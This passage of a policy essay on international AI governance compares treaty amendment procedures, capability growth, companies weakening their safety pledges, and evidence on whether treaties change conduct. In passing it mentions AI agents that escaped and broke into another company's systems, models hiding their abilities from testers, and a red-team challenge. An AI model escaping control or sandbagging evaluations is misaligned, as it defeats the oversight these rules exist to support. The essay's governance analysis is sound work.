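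Dada proposes a coalition of middle powers, each of which controls something the host states need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea produces the fast memory that goes into them, and Japan makes much of the other equipment. Dada admits that each of these sources of leverage is fragile on its own.

A threat to withhold ASML's machines would be serious, but it would work slowly and hurt China more than the United States. American developers could keep using the chips they already have, so the threat wouldn't have restored a model within 18 days. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply. ASML also depends on American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, which Washington could withhold in response.

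Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. That gives Taiwan more leverage than any other place, but it isn't a member of the UN, so it would have no seat or vote in a treaty negotiation there. Sovereign equality protects recognised states, and most governments don't recognise Taiwan.

The coalition would also have a rival in the American-led "Pax Silica", which, according to Chatham House, brings governments together around supply-chain security and economic advantage. A member of that group would risk a lot by joining an embargo against the United States.

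States that **refuse together to ratify** a treaty give up less than they would in an embargo, and the Cancún talks show that refusing together can work. Whether it works depends on how the treaty enters into force. If an AI treaty needed ratification by 60 states, a group of 140 that stayed out would block it. A draft like MIRI's could begin with just the United States and China, so the same 140 could not block it and would lose their chips.

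Poorer countries should probably care more about the entry-into-force clause than about the size of the conference. They also have something to bargain with, because their refusal to join a halt or a cap would matter more in five years than it does now. That gives the host states a reason to offer good terms early, and everyone else a reason not to sign for little in return.

### Evidence that would settle it

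The historical cases support different answers, and comparing drafting histories could also help here. A researcher could take the changes that states without frontier developers requested and a host state opposed, and count how many reached the final text. If a much larger share did so in a convention than in informal texts, the formal equality of treaty-making would be giving those states some influence. If the shares were similar, Steinberg's account would look right for AI.

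Researchers could learn more from the next restriction on a model than from any count. If Washington again wants to cut off foreign users, it might warn its allies, hear their objections and change the order, or it might send another letter late on a Friday afternoon. If allies get a hearing because of an agreement they signed, researchers could ask whether Kenya gets one too, or only governments with chips or data centres to bargain with.

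The "protocols and standards" that Anthropic promised to work on are a smaller test. If the US government publishes them, accepts comments from abroad and changes something as a result, then a country doesn't need to host a developer to influence the rules. A treaty draft would give a clearer answer. Readers could apply the latest computing shares to its clauses on entry into force and blocking amendments, and count the governments that could block either one alone.

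## Can revision procedures keep pace with capability?

Changing a rule takes time even when no government tries to block the change. Suppose every party to an AI treaty agrees to lower the treaty's hacking threshold from 60 to 40. Some existing treaties have procedures that could bring the new threshold into force in about a year. Under others, it might be delayed indefinitely because each party would have to ratify it.

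### Ratification, and treating silence as consent

An ordinary amendment is much like a small new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a demanding version, set out in *Article XV Amendments*:

1. A state proposes an amendment, and the head of the treaty's organisation circulates it.
2. At least a third of the parties ask within 30 days for a conference to consider it.
3. The conference meets at least 60 days after circulation. A majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment, and nobody may vote against it.
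4. Every state that voted for the amendment ratifies it. Thirty days after the last of them does so, it binds all the parties.

The fourth step has no deadline, so one slow parliament can delay the amendment for every state. A government that supports the amendment but expects difficulty ratifying it might help more by abstaining, since only states that vote in favour have to ratify.

Amendments to the founding treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, take effect a year after two-thirds of its members accept them. According to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*, the IMO's assembly adopted those amendments in November 1993, but they didn't take effect until November 2002.

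Amendments to ship safety rules used to stall in the same way. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the treaty on safety at sea, in six different years between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of them received enough acceptances to take effect. An amendment needed acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, and that number grew as more states joined, so an amendment could need more acceptances than the treaty itself had needed. In 1974 governments put the changes into a new convention instead.

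The new convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as amended* gives the procedure:

1. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment, with at least a third of all the parties in the room.
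3. The parties have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the committee chooses one.
4. Unless enough of them object, by number or by shipping tonnage, the amendment takes effect six months later for every party that didn't object. A government can also exempt itself for up to a year.

The shortest possible wait is therefore 18 months from adoption, or two years from first circulation. The IMO says that amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. But according to i-law's list of dates, four sets of amendments adopted between May 2016 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020, about 43 months after the earliest set was adopted.

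Governments had chosen this delay. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) brought back a four-year cycle that the committee had let lapse. An amendment adopted too late for one cycle normally waits for the next, so one adopted just after 1 July 2018 couldn't take effect before January 2024. The committee can make an exception after a serious accident or near miss if similar incidents are likely across much of the fleet. The cycle still seems to apply, since DNV's *IMO MSC 111* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for amendments from the 2026 meeting.

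Shipowners have good reason to want predictable dates because refitting a ship is expensive. SOLAS also applies amendments about ship structure only to new ships, unless an amendment expressly provides otherwise. A similar clause for AI would spare developers from retraining models they had already released, but it would also exempt the models whose misuse had prompted the change.

### Procedures that bind everyone faster

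The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes its technical rules in annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Two-thirds of its council must vote for an annex or an amendment. It then takes effect after three months, or longer if the council chooses, unless a majority of member states disapprove. A state that won't change its own rules to match an amendment must notify ICAO of the difference within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. If AI standards worked this way, the state that hosts a developer could still keep its threshold at 60, as it could with an opt-out clause, but everyone else would at least know about it.

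The *Montreal Protocol*, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives objectors less room to resist changes. Its parties can adjust the limits on chemicals it already controls by a two-thirds vote, provided they have had six months' notice of the proposal and have first tried to reach consensus. The two-thirds once had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, but an amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, instead requires separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties.

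An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that an adjustment takes effect six months after the official notification, unless the decision provides otherwise. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

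The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a quick procedure for changing its lists of chemicals and other technical or administrative parts of its annexes. Its Executive Council has 90 days to recommend a change, and the parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change binds all of them 180 days after the official notification, for a total of about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference of the parties. The negotiators excluded some provisions from this procedure, including the definitions that relate only to challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory. An AI treaty could let experts change a test-score threshold quickly while requiring the slower procedure for changes to the right to enter a data centre.

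ISO committees vote on drafts in several stages, and ISO says a new standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, when national bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023, is therefore due for review by 2028, though members could start sooner.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. It consults experts and adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The Act sets no deadline for updating the threshold. It also sets none for reviewing the code of practice, though the AI Office must encourage reviews. The first version of the code took about ten months to write.

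| Procedure | Who has to agree | Who is bound | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, Chemical Weapons Convention | A majority of all parties with no votes against, then ratification by every state that voted yes | All parties | No limit |
| Tacit acceptance, SOLAS | Two-thirds of parties voting, without enough later objections | Parties that don't object | At least 18 months from adoption |
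| ICAO annexes | Two-thirds of the council, without a majority of states disapproving | All members, apart from differences they notify | At least 3 months from submission to states |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with both separate majorities | All parties | 6 months' notice, then normally 6 months from notification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention lists | The Executive Council with no objection, or else the full conference | All parties | About 12 months if nobody objects |
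| ISO standard | National bodies, by ballot | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | About 3 years to write, with a review within 5 |
| EU code of practice | No fixed voting rule in the AI Act | Its signatories | No fixed period |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, without an objection from Parliament or Council | Developers that sell in the EU | 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts |
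| A company's own policy | The company | The company | As little as a day |

Most of these times leave out the work before a formal proposal. Somebody has to notice the problem, persuade others that it matters and write a draft, and no treaty can set a deadline for that.

### Novichok, 2018 to 2020

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists had never changed before an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Soviet scientists had developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the long process of adding them to the list with the strictest controls.

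| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | The attack in Salisbury |
| 25 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of Novichok agents |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal in five parts |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council declines to recommend Russia's |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to one decision and Burundi to the other |
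| September 2019 | Russia drops the part of its proposal that had caused most trouble |
| 27 November 2019 | The full conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

CBW Events (2019), which reported from the conference, gives the date of the objections. The OPCW, which runs the treaty, confirms the dates of adoption and entry into force in its *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

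The process took 27 months from the attack. Nearly eight months passed before anyone made a formal proposal, another 13 before the conference adopted it, and just over six more before it took effect. If nobody had objected to the joint proposal, it could have been in force by around October 2019, so the objections delayed it by about eight months. The delay also gave the two sides time to bargain. The final list included a further Novichok agent and two families of a different kind of nerve agent, all from Russia's proposal.

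The delay had begun much earlier. Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s but left the agents out of the original negotiations, partly to protect their sources. Even the fastest procedure can't add something to a list while governments are keeping it secret. AI standards have the same problem when a developer keeps a test result to itself or the US government classifies the tests used to decide which models need extra attention.

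*Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (Canada Treaty Series, 2021) says the changes took effect for Canada only on 5 February 2021, eight months after they were supposed to bind all parties. The treaty has no clause that delays a list change for one party, so the gap may reflect Canada's domestic procedures. Reluctance is an unlikely explanation because Canada had co-sponsored the proposal.

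### The Kigali Amendment

The Montreal Protocol's quick adjustments apply only to chemicals it already controls. Manufacturers replaced many of those with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The parties needed a full amendment to limit HFCs.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2009, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the parties first considered it at their meeting in Egypt that year. The United States, Canada and Mexico soon made their own proposal. The African group of 54 countries added its support in 2015, as IGSD (2016) recounts, and the parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 after negotiating all night. UNEP's *Kigali Story* reports that the amendment reached the required 20 ratifications on 17 November 2017 and took effect on 1 January 2019.

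The amendment therefore took about seven years to be adopted and more than two more to take effect. Even then, most of the treaty's 197 parties weren't bound by it, because only 65 countries had ratified it, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019). The 1995 adjustment took eight months and bound every party. Both changes were to the same treaty, so the difference in speed and reach depended on whether the original drafters had already included the chemical in its scope.

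Lowering an AI treaty's hacking threshold from 60 to 40 would be like an adjustment. If the original treaty covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons, extending it to models that hide their abilities from testers could require an amendment like Kigali. Drafters can reduce this risk by defining the treaty's scope broadly at the start, but governments may hesitate to give experts the power to act quickly on dangers that nobody has described yet.

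### How much capability can grow during a delay

If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and a revision takes *L* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L/D*) before the new rule applies.

| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months, the SOLAS minimum | 23 times | 6 times |
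| 27 months, from Salisbury to the new list | 108 times | 14 times |
| 36 months, a typical new ISO standard | 512 times | 35 times |

The doubling times come from research on how long a task AI models can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests models, times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the more recent doubling time at a little over four months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

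If the best models can manage two-hour tasks when officials start an 18-month revision, then by the time the new rule applies they would manage tasks of about 12 hours at the slower rate and 45 hours at the faster one. The rule might look only slightly dated at the slower rate but nearly useless at the faster one.

Nobody can currently say which rate is right for the strongest models. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, a length the best models had reached. The larger factors in the table also assume that the trend continues for years. The IMO needed nine years to amend its founding treaty, and a four-month doubling time sustained for that long would give growth of more than a hundred million times. That figure is more a result of extending an exponential curve too far than a guide to AI in nine years' time.

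Task length isn't a measure of risk either. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, because harm also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards it has and how well potential targets defend themselves. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Risk could jump when a model becomes able to finish the last step of an attack, or fall if defenders got the same model first. The formula is most useful for estimating how out of date the evidence behind a rule may be.

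Parties to a treaty can also reduce the damage from delay by agreeing on changes in advance. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries will cut HFCs in stages by more than 80% over 30 years, without renegotiating each stage. An AI treaty could set a threshold that falls automatically every year unless the parties vote to stop it. A fixed schedule would work badly if progress suddenly sped up or slowed down, but the parties would have to act only when the trend changed.

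### Which rules age fastest

Numbers tied to a particular technology or test tend to become outdated fastest. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is the clearest example, because two trends have affected it in different ways.

Very few models exceeded the threshold when EU lawmakers agreed on it in December 2023, but developers now train much larger ones. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, or 50 times the threshold. Companies rarely publish the figure for their leading models, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. The threshold was meant to cover only the few most advanced models, but it now also covers many that are well behind them.

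Meanwhile, better algorithms have let smaller training runs do more. If the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use has held since December 2023, a developer three years later needs only 1/27 of the computation to match a model from that time. Matching a model that just reached the threshold then would now take about 4 × 10^23 operations, far below the threshold.

The Commission would therefore have to raise the threshold to cover only the frontier, or lower it to keep covering models with a given level of ability. It would face that choice however quickly it could revise the threshold. If the aim is to prevent serious cyberattacks, lowering the threshold makes more sense, though the rule would eventually reach university laboratories. The Act partly avoids this problem by treating the threshold as a presumption. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls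 below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category.

A capability threshold such as 60 successes in 100 simulated attacks doesn't become outdated in the same way when algorithms improve, because it measures what the model can do. But the test does become outdated. Developers may train on similar attacks, companies may fix the flaws it relied on, and eventually every leading model may score close to 100.

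Duties defined by outcome last longer. A duty to prevent a model from helping an unskilled person shut down a hospital would make as much sense in 2030 as in 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines such a duty with lists of chemicals. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that the treaty prohibits any use of a chemical's toxicity to harm people deliberately, so using Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before the treaty listed it. Listing it added duties to declare facilities and accept inspections. An AI treaty could do the same, with a general duty that applies from the start and a list of tests that inspectors use to decide where to look.

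The lists still have gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the 2019 changes omitted another family of Novichok agents that a former Soviet chemist had already described in a book. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, thinks any list is limited as a way to apply a general ban, and suggests that the parties reaffirm and clarify the ban itself.

Outcome duties have a serious weakness because somebody has to decide when a developer has breached one. Company safety frameworks, which rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", already show the difficulty. Google DeepMind once defined one of its thresholds as a model that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It later replaced the number and dates with a comparison to "historical rates". The new wording will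 stay current for longer, but it would be much harder for an outsider to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

### Fast revision can loosen a rule

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) looked at the twelve developers with published frameworks, compared successive versions for seven of them, and traced what happened to each commitment. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies that can revise their standards fastest have therefore mostly used that speed to promise less, although they also added 173 new commitments.

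The best-known case is Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that the new one keeps the option to delay if Anthropic has a "significant lead", or if there is strong evidence that every company developing highly capable models has robust safety measures. If competitors go ahead with weaker protections, Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" its own work.

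Defenders of the rewrite argue that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work, and that regular public risk reports and more outside review will do more good. They could be right, and a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on. But a promise to pause gives little reassurance if the company can drop it as soon as competition makes stopping expensive. The earlier pledge was most valuable in that situation, and the new policy no longer promises a delay there.

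Anthropic also made a similar promise when it signed the EU's code of practice, and it can't rewrite that one, although it still judges for itself whether a risk is acceptable. A slow revision procedure is an advantage for a rule that has to hold when its authors are under pressure.

The changes in such rewrites are hard to identify. Zhu compared the new version of Anthropic's policy with the company's account of the revision and found 86 material changes. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. The account did not specifically identify 58 of the 86 changes, including 27 that it did not mention even in general terms. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

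Readers couldn't identify 64% of material changes from the accounts that companies published. Companies left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). Zhu doesn't infer that the omissions were deliberate, since the people who write a summary may be most interested in the new parts.

These figures need some caution because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Looser criteria cut the share of changes that readers couldn't identify from 64% to 30%. A weaker promise may also be a sensible correction to one that never worked, but the study doesn't try to judge this. The finding that most changes weakened promises seems safer, because it held up when other models recoded a sample.

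The law has made these revisions more visible without slowing them down. California only requires companies to explain a revision afterwards. Under the EU code, companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why they changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu would also make companies list every material change and say whether it tightens or loosens the framework. Legislators could go further and let a company tighten its framework immediately but require 90 days' notice before any loosening. Companies would argue about which changes count as loosening, especially when a single revision raises one threshold and adds a new safeguard.

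### Who decides when limits relax

A treaty that temporarily caps AI training also needs a way to decide when the cap can rise. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke looked for a model in earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was achieved. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

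Finke considers several conditions for relaxing a cap and finds problems with all of them. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI incidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge whether the danger had fallen enough, but governments might weigh the dangers differently from the panel and resent handing over the decision.

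Technical tests might give the experts firmer evidence, although they can also mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. None of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's cap after the first result would have been premature.

Finke therefore recommends that the cap apply from the start and last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The governments would then have to agree to them, because Finke thinks the organisation acting alone might make them too strict or too lax for some governments. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let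 it end.

This gives the experts time and leaves the final decision with governments, which seems sensible. But it favours whichever state most wants the cap to end, because that state only has to refuse both the conditions and the extension. If the cap instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, the most cautious state would have the advantage, and governments might be less willing to join. A compromise would be to continue the cap unless two-thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, voted to end it.

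Five years is also a long time to leave a compute cap unchanged. If better algorithms tripled training efficiency every year, a training run at the cap would achieve after five years what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. The organisation would therefore need the power to lower the cap well before it had decided when to raise it.

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest builders have taken roughly that long to build a large AI data centre, so the other parties would have some time to respond before an outsider caught up with them. In a study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

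### Timing revisions from the first warning

Researchers could learn a lot by timing real revisions from the first public evidence of a problem. For each revision, they would need the dates of the warning, the formal proposal, the adoption, the entry into force and the new rule's first use. In the Novichok case, more than a quarter of the time had passed before there was a proposal. If AI rules follow the same pattern, governments might gain more from paying people to watch for problems and prepare drafts than from shortening the period for objections.

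Researchers could start from the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and record when each company, technical body and government changed a rule because of it, and whether the change made the rule stricter. If voluntary texts changed within months and binding ones took years, that would support leaving technical details to a faster body. If voluntary texts changed quickly but the changes mostly loosened existing promises, governments would have a good reason to control the threshold themselves.

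Without waiting for another incident, the safety institutes could run an exercise in which they receive evidence that a hacking threshold is too high, and time how long they take to agree on a new one. A second exercise could give them evidence that the threshold is too low, with developers pressing them to raise it. The Commission could run a more public test by announcing a review of its 10^25 threshold and publishing the date of each step.

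## Do voluntary standards or treaties change conduct?

Much of the dispute over who should write frontier AI standards depends on whether anyone follows them. A technical body might lower the threshold on a hacking test from 60 to 40 within weeks of a warning, but that protects nobody if developers keep releasing models that score 50. It hardly matters that company engineers draft good voluntary standards if companies ignore them, and a small country gains little from a vote on a treaty that states ignore.

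A company can also comply with a text without changing its conduct. The text has an effect only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. Companies already advertise what their new models can do, so keeping a promise to publish this is weak evidence that the promise matters. Keeping a promise to hold back a finished model is much better evidence, because doing so is expensive.

### Promises to the White House

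Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

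The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on the indicators that cost them least:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
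| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, the commitment most relevant to theft. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%, but 17% must be the correct one if the paper's other figures are right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five met at most two of the three indicators each. That makes at most 10 out of a possible 48, or 20.8%.

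The study is better evidence about disclosure than about conduct. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but sensibly not disclose how. Some high scores are just as uninformative, since companies that made no audio or images still got credit for labelling them.

The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' conduct. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case some of the highest-scoring companies changed the least.

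### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised something easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework. Twenty had signed by early 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve with a framework and six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had partly met the commitment. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

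The count of companies with published frameworks had already reached twelve in METR's March 2025 edition, soon after the deadline, and was still twelve in Zhu's 2026 study of revisions. The companies that missed the deadline seem to have faced no consequence serious enough to make them publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can account for at most ten of the twelve.

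Not every framework includes the Seoul promise to stop in an extreme case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The finding for Anthropic is out of date because METR used version 2.2 of the company's policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, beginning with the February 2026 rewrite that weakened the promise to pause.

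*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores aren't surprising, since those industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of the gap isn't due to missing science.

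Their more serious finding for compliance is that most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". A company that considers a pause and decides against it has kept its word. An outsider often can't tell whether a company has broken such a promise, because the promise requires so little.

METR counts the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues grade what they contain, but neither checks whether developers follow them when doing so requires a sacrifice. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 clearly required one, but it came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so the public attention and the fear of new laws might have produced a pause even if OpenAI had never published a framework.

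### What 224 studies found about treaties

Binding agreements between states don't have an obviously better record. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 quantitative studies and pooled the results of 82 higher-quality ones in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They found that trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect.

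In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman compare four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement mechanisms, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman call enforcement the only design choice "with the potential to improve effectiveness", which is a weaker claim than that it works. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep, so adding penalties to an unpopular treaty might just lead members to leave.

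Two of their other results matter for the choice between treaties and informal agreements. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because drafters weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. If negotiating and signing produce most of a treaty's effect, an informal agreement might achieve much of it without the years of ratification.

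The World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers is meant to stop rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses, but the evidence of its effect is discouraging. Four years after its adoption, researchers interviewed officials and other informed people in four high-income countries. According to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, most said the code had produced no significant change in policy or regulation, and they had said much the same after eleven months.

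The "mostly failed" in the title of Hoffman and colleagues' paper should be read cautiously, though, because finding no measurable effect doesn't show that there was none. Statistical comparisons also work badly for treaties that nearly every state has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol, because there are hardly any non-members to compare. Some of the pooled results are also hard to interpret as effects of a treaty. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but it seems unlikely that the convention caused it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards. In that case, the association would partly reflect which kinds of state join.

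### States that already meant to comply

Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders can overstate its effect if many members already complied before joining. Suppose ten of twenty states join a treaty that requires testing of frontier models. Before the treaty, eight of the ten members and two of the ten outsiders already required tests. A year later, nine members and three outsiders do. The gap between the groups is 60 percentage points, but it was just as large before the treaty, so the treaty may have had no effect.

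Political scientists have debated this question in the case of the International Monetary Fund. Article VIII of its founding treaty limits how far members can restrict payments for ordinary trade, and Beth Simmons had found that states which accepted it generally complied. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein asked whether the commitment made them comply, or whether the conditions that led them to accept it would have done so anyway. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both constrain states and screen for those likely to comply. They also objected that von Stein's statistical correction depended on strong assumptions.

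Researchers can compare each state with its own past, compare members with similar non-members, or model the decision to join and adjust for it. All three methods rely on observable data, which don't include a government's private intentions. Pooling many studies doesn't remove an error that most of them share. One safeguard is to check whether studies with stronger methods get different results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a review that pools studies, includes this check.

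If states mostly join treaties they already mean to keep, studies will exaggerate how much treaties change conduct, and even the poor results found outside trade will be too favorable. But a useful treaty can look harmful if the states with the worst problems join it in search of help or approval.

The first states to join an AI treaty would probably be those that could comply easily. States without frontier developers could meet a testing requirement with almost no effort, so a review after two years might find nearly perfect compliance and almost no effect. The United States and China would be the informative cases, but even they might agree only to what they already intended to do. The treaty could still be worthwhile if it later stopped a new government, or one that had just fallen behind, from abandoning the tests.

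Breaches of trade treaties are also easier to notice and punish than breaches of an AI treaty might be. An exporter that loses sales to an illegal tariff notices quickly and complains to its government, which can threaten tariffs of its own. If an AI laboratory skips a test, people outside it might not notice until much later. Belfield's plan to withhold chips from uncertified states would create a penalty comparable to retaliatory tariffs, but someone would still have to detect the breach.

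### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a binding rule can fail when nobody can check compliance. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both from the final text. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

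The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. So the treaty neither constrained the Soviet Union nor screened out a state that intended to cheat. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation. It could have begun producing biological agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order to prepare for war.

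Britain and the United States got their best evidence of the Soviet programme in October 1989, when the director of one of its main facilities defected. They pressed Soviet leaders about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to allow access to its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

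A treaty without inspections also can't reassure a suspicious government that an honest one is complying. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, American agencies used a double agent to convince Moscow that the work was continuing in secret. They stopped in 1971, before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Leitenberg doubts that this affected the Soviet decision, but Soviet officials who believed the story could not have sent inspectors to check it.

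Inspections might not have been enough, because many biological facilities have legitimate uses and the convention sends complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The poor results for oversight in Poirier and Hoffman's review also suggest this, since finding a breach achieves little if nobody can act on it. An AI treaty would have a similar weakness if the United States or China could break it and block any penalty against itself, even with inspectors in every data centre.

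The convention still had some value after the breach. It made the programme illegal, which gave Britain and the United States a better basis for their demands. Later, American and European aid to convert the civilian facilities gave outsiders access to them. But the convention had been in force for more than fourteen years when the defector arrived. An AI agreement would need a faster way to learn of breaches, such as legal protection for employees who report them.

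### The cost of getting caught

The possible consequences of breaking an AI rule differ enormously:

| What the developer or state breaks | Who can respond | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| A company policy or voluntary pledge | Customers, employees and the press | Loss of reputation |
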